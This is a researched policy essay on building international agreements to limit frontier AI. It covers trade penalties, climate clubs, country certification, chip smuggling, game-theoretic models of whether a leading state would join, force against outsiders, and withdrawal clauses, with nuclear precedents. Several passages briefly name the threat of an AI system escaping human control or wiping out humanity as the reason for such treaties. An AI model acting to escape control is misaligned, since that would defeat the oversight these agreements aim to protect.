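A penalty just above 0.625 would let the original four members draw in everyone else without any help. But penalties usually hurt the states that impose them too. If penalising an outsider lowers each member's payoff by 0.1, four members facing sixteen outsiders would lose 1.6 each, more than three times what they gain from the treaty. Nineteen members facing one outsider would lose only 0.1 each. So the threat is least believable when the treaty is small, which is also when the threat is most needed.

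Members can pay other states to join when the penalty alone is too small to persuade them. With the 0.25 penalty and no cost to members, the fifth state loses 1.5 by joining, the sixth 1.25, and so on down to 0.25 for the tenth. The original four could cover these losses with a total of 5.25, and the remaining ten states would then join without payment. Each of the four would pay about 1.3 once, and its gain would rise from 0.5 to 16.5.

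The Montreal Protocol grew in roughly this way. In the OECD's account, the fund brought in India and China, which gave the treaty a critical mass, and trade restrictions then made membership worthwhile for nearly everyone else. Real states differ, though, and a state that sees others being paid has a reason to hold out for payment itself, as India and China successfully did.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tried to work out how large the penalty for staying out of a greenhouse gas treaty would have to be. A *club* is an agreement whose members share benefits that outsiders don't get. Each member of Nordhaus's club would keep its domestic price of carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

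Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions more than slightly was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff left many outside, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty stays the same.

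The result is encouraging for modest commitments but much less so for deep ones, and it depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that members gain slightly from charging the tariff, because foreign sellers bear part of it, which makes the threat believable. The second is that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own, although real governments often do.

Barrett (2008) raised similar doubts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, before Nordhaus published the model. He wrote that a climate treaty must enforce participation, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so might lack credibility and legitimacy. Poor countries would have some reason to call them illegitimate, since rich countries emitted most of the greenhouse gases accumulated in the atmosphere. Nordhaus also accepted that governments would probably have to change international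 trade law to permit the tariff.

No government has tried the full design. The Group of Seven launched a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it has no tariff on outsiders. The 2015 Paris climate agreement has no trade penalties either. Barrett, who tested the agreement's approach in an experimental game, told Inside Climate News that it does not give countries enough assurance that others will do their part (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

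For AI, a general tariff would be practical because customs officers would not need to know which goods involved AI. Its main weakness, as in the model at $100 a tonne, is that the penalty may be too small to persuade a government to join. A government that expects frontier AI to bring it enormous wealth or military power would be unlikely to give that up to avoid a 5% tariff, though one that merely finds safety rules a nuisance might well accept them.

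### An organisation that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for applying trade penalties to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulation meets them. The organization would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would examine the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn an American or Chinese developer's secrets.

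To be certified, a country might have to license the development of models above about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, and would then only have to punish the violations the organisation found. This would keep the cost of joining low for states with little AI industry.

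In the basic version, each member decides whether to penalise uncertified countries. It could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and refuse to sell them chips or other inputs for building AI. In the strong version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A member that wanted to be lenient with a violator would have to get the rules changed or risk losing its own certificate.

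The strong version addresses the problem of the four members who would rather not pay for penalties. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left, the others would have to cut off trade with it, and some might leave instead. Their departure would increase the pressure on the rest, and the treaty might then fall back to the basic version or collapse. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, would make the import ban one of the standards and leave the export ban optional.

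Trager and colleagues borrow from three existing systems:

- **Aviation:** The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessment, and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.
- **Shipping:** The International Maritime Organization sets standards and audits its members. Port authorities can inspect foreign ships and hold those that are unsafe.
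- **Money laundering:** The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven founded in 1989, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then become more wary of dealing with them.

These systems have a good record, though it is limited evidence that they work. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of that improvement. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody knows how much this reduced money laundering.

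All three systems also have an easy place to stop a violator. An aircraft has to land, a ship has to dock, and a large payment usually passes through a bank. But a developer can send an AI model across a border over the internet in a few hours, or run it abroad and let users reach it online.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use a global summit to set milestones, with the structure agreed within six months. Britain held the first such summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it produced a declaration and some plans for testing models, not a certification system. Three years later, no international body certifies countries' AI regulation. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so even if fully implemented, it would not have stopped a race between armed forces.

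The United States briefly tried something like the export half. In January 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the outgoing Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers, gave eighteen close allies preferential access, and for the first time put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. A country's tier depended more on its relations with the United States than on its AI safety laws, and other governments had no vote on the tiers. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025.

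### Finding the AI in a product

A ban on imports that "contain" AI would be hard for customs officers to apply. The Montreal Protocol addressed the same difficulty with CFCs by treating the chemicals separately from two groups of products.

| | Montreal Protocol | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted item | CFCs: parties banned trade with non-parties | Advanced chips and model weights |
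| Products containing it | Refrigerators and five other kinds: parties banned imports from non-parties | A robot or phone with a model installed |
| Products made with it | Electronics cleaned with CFCs: parties considered a ban and rejected it | A car or medicine designed with AI |

In UNEP's *Decision V/17* (1993), the parties concluded that it was "not feasible" to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them. Their experts had found that a circuit board cleaned with CFCs kept no detectable trace of them, and that the range of such products was huge. Finding the small amounts involved would have cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth.

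A car designed with an unsafe AI model carries no trace of the model. As companies use AI for more of their work, a rule on products made with AI would cover almost everything a country exports. Trager and colleagues suggest that certificates could follow a product through its supply chain, as they already do for wood from well-managed forests, and that new technical standards can record where a digital file came from. This would help with honest companies, but a dishonest developer could build on downloaded weights, or distil a foreign model, without disclosing it.

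Online services are a more realistic target because governments can see who runs them. In January 2025, for example, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download and run DeepSeek's open-weight models. An import ban would therefore mostly affect companies that sell AI under their own names. That may be enough to influence a government that wants its AI industry to export.

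Trade law is a further obstacle. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) explains that Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally prohibits import quotas, licensing requirements and similar limits. Other articles allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, and for a state's essential security interests. Trager and colleagues think restrictions on AI would probably qualify.

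When a government invokes the health exception, judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. The danger need not be certain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an asbestos dispute in which the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists. That would help a government that relied on experts who feared superintelligence, even if other experts dismissed the danger.

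The contribution requirement is harder to meet. If customs officers cannot tell which goods involve uncertified AI, a ban will miss many of those goods and block some harmless ones, and judges may doubt that it protects anyone. A ban on chip exports or on a named online service would be easier to defend than one on everything made with AI. A ban would also be easier to defend if the treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that meet its standards. Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties in its own name, would need an exemption of this kind.

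According to a diplomat's oral history published by ADST, people at the ozone talks were unsure how restrictions on trade with non-parties would fit with GATT. The negotiators adopted the restrictions anyway, and no state ever brought a case against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits trade in certain chemicals with non-parties. States may be less tolerant of such restrictions for AI, because far more money is at stake and a safety rule could easily be used to protect a domestic industry. But the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that lost a case could appeal and leave it unresolved.

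### What members could offer

Chips are the obvious reward, since most countries want them and a few suppliers control them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the scholar Haydn Belfield, who has called American restrictions on sales to China "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips. But sellers cannot yet verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect every diversion through a third country, or prevent an excluded state from renting the same computing power in someone else's data centre. A country could also keep the chips it had received after it stopped following the rules.

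Cloud access is easier to withdraw than exported chips, because the hardware stays in a member's data centre. This makes it a better inducement from the supplier's point of view, but it is less attractive to customers, since few governments would want hospitals or tax offices to depend on a service that another country can switch off in a dispute.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore a technology that might reduce this conflict. A security processor attached to each AI chip would prove to others what the chip had been doing, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. The rules on each chip could expire unless several governments approved an update. A member could then own its chips while other members kept some power to stop it from misusing them.

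Whoever approves the updates would also have power over everyone else. Aarne and Petrie note that one approver could refuse to sign until the others made concessions, and that some people might welcome this if it forced a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. They suggest letting a share of the approvers extend the old rules during a disagreement. The chips are still a proposal, and suspicious governments would have to agree on a design with no hidden weakness.

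Members could also share what AI produces. Trager and colleagues want their proposed organisation, or a separate one, to spread safe AI technology and access to its benefits. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid only the added cost of complying. A comparable AI fund might pay for regulators and inspections, which would cost little in most countries. Compensating a country such as the United Arab Emirates for giving up plans to become an AI power would cost far more.

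A benefit gives countries a reason to join only if it is limited to members. An AI-designed malaria drug sold to everyone would give no country a reason to join, but few people would accept withholding it from sick children because their government had not ratified a treaty. Restricting access to frontier models raises fewer moral objections, but that access is worth less than it seems because outsiders can download models that are only a few months behind.

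Suppliers can also undercut the offer by selling to countries that stay out. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models. A country that can buy such a package without joining the treaty has little reason to accept inspections for it. The suppliers would have to agree not to sell to non-members. Trager and colleagues recommend this, citing export-control groups that forbid members to undercut one another.

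A security guarantee might appeal to states that fear their neighbours' AI more than they want their own. Members could promise to defend one another against AI-assisted cyberattacks, or to share defensive tools. Security guarantees helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty gain members. But Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain signed assurances of its security in 1994, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A guarantee is probably worth most when it comes with visible help, such as engineers already working on the country's defences.

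### Why the leader would join

Such penalties and rewards have much less influence on the leading country. Other states would struggle to withhold chips from the country that designs them, or to tempt it with models weaker than its own. This hardly mattered for the Montreal Protocol, because the largest producer already wanted to act. The leader in AI would have to believe that a treaty is better than its chances in a race.

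Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of that choice, with two rival powers and four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value of a treaty that both keep. They set it at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great war or loss of control over AI.
- **P(W | D)** is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to break the treaty.

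Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state keeps the treaty as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

For example, if they value winning at 1.5 and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the state would keep the treaty unless it had at least a 74% chance of winning by breaking it. They defend the 10% partly with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind.

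Aarne and Petrie treat joining as the same choice with unequal starting points. A state that is well ahead might have an 80% chance of winning without a treaty. They say that joining could still be in its interest with plausible values, but under their own example values staying out is slightly better. Multiplying the value of winning (1.5), the chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.9) and the chance of winning (0.8) gives 1.08, compared with 1 for the treaty. The leader would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if it valued winning below about 1.39.

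The next table shows what racing is worth to this leader under other assumptions. It joins if the figure is below 1.

| Value of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 2.00 |

Whether a state joins depends heavily on how much it values winning. Aarne and Petrie set this value at 1.5, a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have and states that value every gain in territory and resources equally. They think winning could be worth anywhere from 2 to 10 to the second kind of state. A leader that valued winning at 5 would not join even if it thought a race had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

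The laggard can offer the leader a concession to join the treaty. At the example values, a concession worth a little over 0.08 would be enough. The laggard would still come out well ahead, because the treaty gives it 1 and racing gives it only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27. If the two could transfer value freely, a bargain would exist whenever U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) was below 2, the treaty's combined value to both. With winning worth 5 and a 10% risk, the product is 4.5, and any concession large enough to persuade the leader would leave the laggard worse off than racing.

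China might, for example, accept a smaller allowance of chips than the United States, or open its data centres to inspectors first. Such terms would add to its existing suspicion of a slowdown, and could become a grievance like Japan's naval ratio. A concession outside AI, such as China offering more reliable supplies of rare-earth metals, might cause less resentment. Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol was similarly won with a concession outside climate policy.

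The model probably makes the treaty look slightly too attractive. Losing to a human rival is worth 0 in the model, although the paper acknowledges that a state would prefer this to losing to an AI that wiped out everyone. If losing to a human rival were worth 0.3, racing would be worth about 1.13 to the leader at the example values. The model also assumes that the leader knows its chances of winning.

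Better evidence of danger could do more than any concession to bring states into the treaty. If winning is worth 1.5, a risk of catastrophe above one-third makes racing worse than the treaty, even for a state certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie print the general threshold as 1 ÷ U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W).) The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had a similar effect on the Montreal negotiations, because governments could see the damage while they still had time to stop it. A state leading in AI might get no such warning until it was too late.

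## Countries that stay outside and countries that leave

Some governments will reject whatever the members of an AI agreement offer, and some that join will later want to leave. A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, but members can still affect outsiders a great deal by choosing what to sell and whom to admit. The harshest proposals also include bombing.

### What outsiders gain and lose

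If the United States and China stopped training larger models, Brazil would be safer from those models without giving anything up. It might also gain business. *Leakage* is the movement of a restricted activity from members' territory to that of non-parties. Economists who study carbon taxes measure it as a rate:

leakage rate = increase outside the agreement ÷ reduction inside it

If members cut AI training by 100 units and outsiders add 30, the leakage rate is 30%. This measure works well for a problem like online fraud, where each unsafe model adds a little harm, but poorly for superintelligence, where one large training run outside the agreement could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

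Researchers can move to a country outside the agreement within weeks. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would cap AI training, estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large budget to build a frontier model. The departure of a few dozen researchers could therefore matter.

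Computing power can leak to a country without any hardware crossing its border. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a nominally Singaporean company, Megaspeed, that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal, although American rules restricted sales of the same chips to China.

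Leakage also makes governments less willing to join. In a post, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, expects companies to lobby against membership if foreign rivals can avoid the cost of safety rules. Members must also pay to monitor every outsider, which costs each of them most when the treaty is new and has few members.

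Non-members may lose more than they gain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would by default refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other processor made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Chipmakers introduced that technology around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in modern phones. A government might accept having no AI data centres, but a shortage of phones would be much harder to explain to voters. Non-members could still rent AI chips in members' data centres under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues mention banning that too.

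### Pressure without consent

States are mostly free to refuse to deal with one another. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act, such as denying visas, *retorsion*. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did break a friendship treaty between the two countries.

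| What members do to an outsider | Do they need its consent? |
|---|---|
| Refuse to sell it chips or rent it computing power | No, unless they promised access in a trade agreement |
| Refuse visas to its researchers | No |
| Ban its AI products | No, within the limits of trade law |
| Send inspectors to its data centres | Yes |
| Sabotage or bomb its data centres | Yes, unless self-defence or a Security Council decision justifies it |

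The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would in effect set rules for countries that haven't joined. Article I would let only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article II would presume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If India stayed out and an Indian company trained a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, members would treat India as having broken a limit it never accepted and presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence.

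The United Nations Security Council could impose such a limit lawfully, because UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto a similar decision on AI.

### A halt without every country

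MIRI's team argues that a halt to dangerous AI development can work even if some countries never join. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.
2. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they are in countries that could join.
3. Members can deny outsiders new chips, chipmaking machines and unmonitored cloud services, while the chips that outsiders already own wear out.
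4. Members' intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project elsewhere, and members could then sanction, sabotage or destroy it.
5. An outsider would therefore expect to fail, and would do better to join and share the benefits.

MIRI accepts that a pause cannot remove the risk completely without global coverage, and it hopes for at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has. Its plan also needs the participation of the United States, China, and the places that control the chip supply, including Taiwan and the Netherlands.

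### Smuggled chips

American export controls are the closest existing test of the plan. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's total. Court cases and news reports covered nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Investigators might catch anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of all smuggling, so the estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

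Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware has been smuggled in total, which is higher than Epoch AI's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million processors, depending on the model. SemiAnalysis has not published its count.

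Inspections did not always help. Prosecutors in New York allege that one group used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had reportedly imported, though Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

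Fewer chips would probably leak under a treaty that included China than this record suggests. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and Chinese companies are by far the richest customers for them. If China joined, it would go from being the largest buyer to helping enforce the treaty. The coalition would also track each new chip from the factory, which the American controls did not do.

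But even a small number of smuggled chips would let an outsider exceed the draft's cap. Suppose an outsider obtained 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate, or 6,600 H100s. At 2025 prices these would cost about $200 million before the smugglers' profit. If each chip performed 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the outsider would reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three and a half days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take almost a year. Withholding chips would therefore do little to keep outsiders under the cap, but it could prevent most of them from doing the largest training runs for some time.

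### Chips made in China

China might one day no longer need smuggled chips. By early 2026, Chinese chipmakers had about 343 immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, according to an American research centre cited in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). These machines are a generation behind ASML's best, but with the right supporting equipment, just one of the most common type could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor.

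China has also begun to make such machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass production by July and would deliver the first units this year. In June, the AI Futures Project had not expected commercial-scale production until the mid-2030s. That forecast may be less wrong than it looks, because *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year against ASML's 130, and China's prototype of the more advanced kind had not yet made a chip.

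Memory is another bottleneck for China. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei sells some without naming its source.

China can already make large numbers of AI chips, though not the best ones. An agreement that left China out could slow its developers but not stop them. If China is a member, MIRI's premise about chips is strong, because no other likely outsider comes close to having its own supply chain.

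### Downloaded models and better algorithms

A country outside the agreement could start from a downloaded model only a few months behind the best. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they would prohibit anyone from training an old model further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, could reach that limit in about five months, and inspectors would have no right to look for such a cluster in a country that had not joined.

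MIRI also expects that outsiders with few chips could not run the best existing models cheaply. That may keep them out of the market for AI services, but it would not stop a government that wanted a model for its own use, since a set-up of 64 H100s would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to speed up work on superintelligence. That assumption is much weaker now. They also warned that once models can automate much of AI research, an agreement must control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Members could do that only in their own data centres.

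Better algorithms help outsiders in another way. If today's best models take *R* times more computation than an outsider can afford, and the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the outsider can match them after

log *R* ÷ log *g* years.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that *g* is about 3. Progress would probably slow if members stopped their own researchers, so the table also shows an illustrative rate of 1.5.

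| Outsider's computing power, as a share of what today's best models took | Years to match them if *g* = 3 | Years if *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| One-thousandth | 6.3 | 17.0 |

MIRI says that a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage, and the table broadly supports this. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold, which equals almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

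The ageing of outsiders' chips also helps less than MIRI suggests. If an outsider lost a fifth of its chips each year while algorithms improved threefold, its effective computing power would still multiply by 2.4 each year. Its share of the world's total might shrink, because new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

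### Rented chips and travelling researchers

Cloud services are easier to control, because the chips stay where members can inspect them and members can cut off a customer. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power, so closing the rental market would matter. Closing it would require every country with large data centres to join, including Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states.

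Researchers are harder to control. MIRI wants members to forbid their people to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, with arrest as a possible penalty. A state may apply such a law to its own citizens abroad, but it has much less authority over an Indian engineer who returns home from a job in California. MIRI also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would at least make them more expensive for countries outside the agreement to hire.

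A halt without worldwide membership could probably last several years if the United States, China, the chip suppliers and the main hosts of data centres all took part. It would become less reliable each year, particularly if AI systems sped up the search for better algorithms.

### Force as a last resort

The final premise is that members would stop an outsider's project by force if everything else failed. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance, such as the one between Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Such an alliance aims to defeat a threat it cannot deter, and rivals join because they fear the threat more than each other. MIRI acknowledges that superintelligence is not yet a clear threat and is not a hostile foreign state. Governments are unlikely to fight over another country's data centre unless they come to see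 superintelligence as a threat similar to an invading army.

Article XII of the draft sets out what members could do when there is credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Members would normally try trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. After that, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action.

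The article also contains safeguards. The attacking state must publish its reasons and its targets, state what would make it stop, and limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat and its limits because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one, and because a written rule can define when force is unacceptable.

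An attack does not require a prior vote. The Executive Council reviews it afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

### Does self-defence cover a data centre?

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves every state's right of self-defence. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that states could not wait for it to attack because it would emerge too quickly and do too much damage.

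Article 51 is difficult to apply here because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a company training a model is not attacking anyone. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. They usually trace this rule to an exchange between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state wrote that the need for self-defence must be overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate, a test that few training runs would meet.

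Israel made a similar argument in 1981, after it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

Some governments argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. This argument is stronger for superintelligence than for a reactor, because after a reactor is finished a bomb still has to be built and delivered, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a finished AI system might escape control almost at once. But the argument would require good evidence that a particular training run was dangerous. Article II replaces that evidence with a presumption based on the size of the run, and its cap is lower than the size of the runs that produced some models people already use without catastrophe.

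A treaty between members also cannot take away an outsider's right of self-defence. If the United States bombed a data centre in a non-party country, China and the other members would have promised not to retaliate, but the country itself, having made no such promise, could claim to be the victim of an armed attack and respond with force. Members could agree to accept intervention on their territory, as African Union members did for genocide and other grave crimes. For action against a state that had stayed out, a Security Council decision would be a much better legal basis than the treaty.

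### How hard should leaving be?

Article XV of the draft would make leaving difficult. A member could withdraw only if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a phrase also found in older arms treaties. During the 12-month notice period, it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to Article XII. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found. By comparison, a party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice without surrendering anything.

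For South Korea, leaving could mean dismantling factories that supply much of the world's memory chips. Such a severe condition might deter South Korea from leaving, but it might equally deter it from joining. It would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China, whose departure would do the most damage.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. The figure is based on a hypothetical country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction began could leave by the time the outsider was ready to train. This notice period is shorter than those in roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements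 that an earlier study examined. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

This calculation protects a member that leaves because an outsider is catching up. It does much less to protect the remaining members from one that leaves to race, because that country would already have its data centres and could prepare its training run during the notice period.

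An exit clause can still persuade a cautious government to join. Suppose a government sees an 80% chance that an agreement will work, which it values at 3. It sees a 20% chance that an outsider will overtake the members, which would cost it 15 if it could not leave. Joining is then worth

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15 = −0.6,

so it refuses. If leaving in time would cut the loss to 5, joining becomes worth 1.4. But its rival would have the same right. If an easy exit creates a 20% chance that the rival walks out and gains a lead, which also costs 5, and so reduces the chance of success to 60%, joining is worth

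0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2,

and the government refuses again. The best exit clause would let members leave when an outsider threatens them and make it hard to leave for any other reason. Unfortunately, a government that wanted to race would claim that an outsider was catching up.

Finke also proposes that the whole agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on computation, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke found no comparable treaty that set specific criteria for its own end.

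A fixed term reassures governments that they are not giving up AI progress forever. But it also favors any member that wants the limits to end, because that member only has to withhold its agreement until the five years run out. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so a member that wants looser limits must persuade the Executive Council. Finke notes that developers under a fixed term could also spend the last years preparing to race if they expect the limits to end.

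A country might still be able to leave an agreement that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal when an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances radically changes the obligations a party has yet to perform. Finke suggests that an outsider coming close to overtaking the members could count as such a change. That seems doubtful, since parties that agreed on rules about outsiders plainly foresaw them.

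### North Korea left and Iran stayed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, in a dispute over inspections of its plutonium programme, it gave notice that it was leaving. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that only one day of notice remained. The treaty requires three months. (Finke gives six.)

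Many parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never accepted North Korea's withdrawal as valid, but the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute. At later meetings, officials kept North Korea's nameplate out of sight to avoid deciding whether it was still a member.

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, 45 months after it announced for the second time that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could not agree on an effective response in that time, so a longer notice period would have made little difference. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons and built more. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994 but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

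Removing North Korea's reactor and plutonium before it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would have been far more useful. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear material to require its return if the buyer leaves the NPT. Article XV applies a similar idea to chips, but North Korea is very unlikely to have surrendered its plutonium just because a treaty required it.

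Members would have much less time to respond to a country leaving an AI agreement. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in just over three weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or members could put important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the agreement. These measures would work even against a state that left without notice, but few armies or banks would want to depend on computers that a rival could disable.

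Iran's experience suggests that using force against a treaty member may push it to leave. Iran was still in the NPT when Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Scher and colleagues cite those strikes as a precedent for Article XII. After further attacks in 2026, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, argued that the treaty had not protected Iran from nuclear powers or from repeated strikes, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* notes that leaving would free Iran from routine inspections.

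In September the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider withdrawing from the NPT, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). On 15 November another lawmaker was still calling withdrawal a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), so Iran seems not to have left yet.

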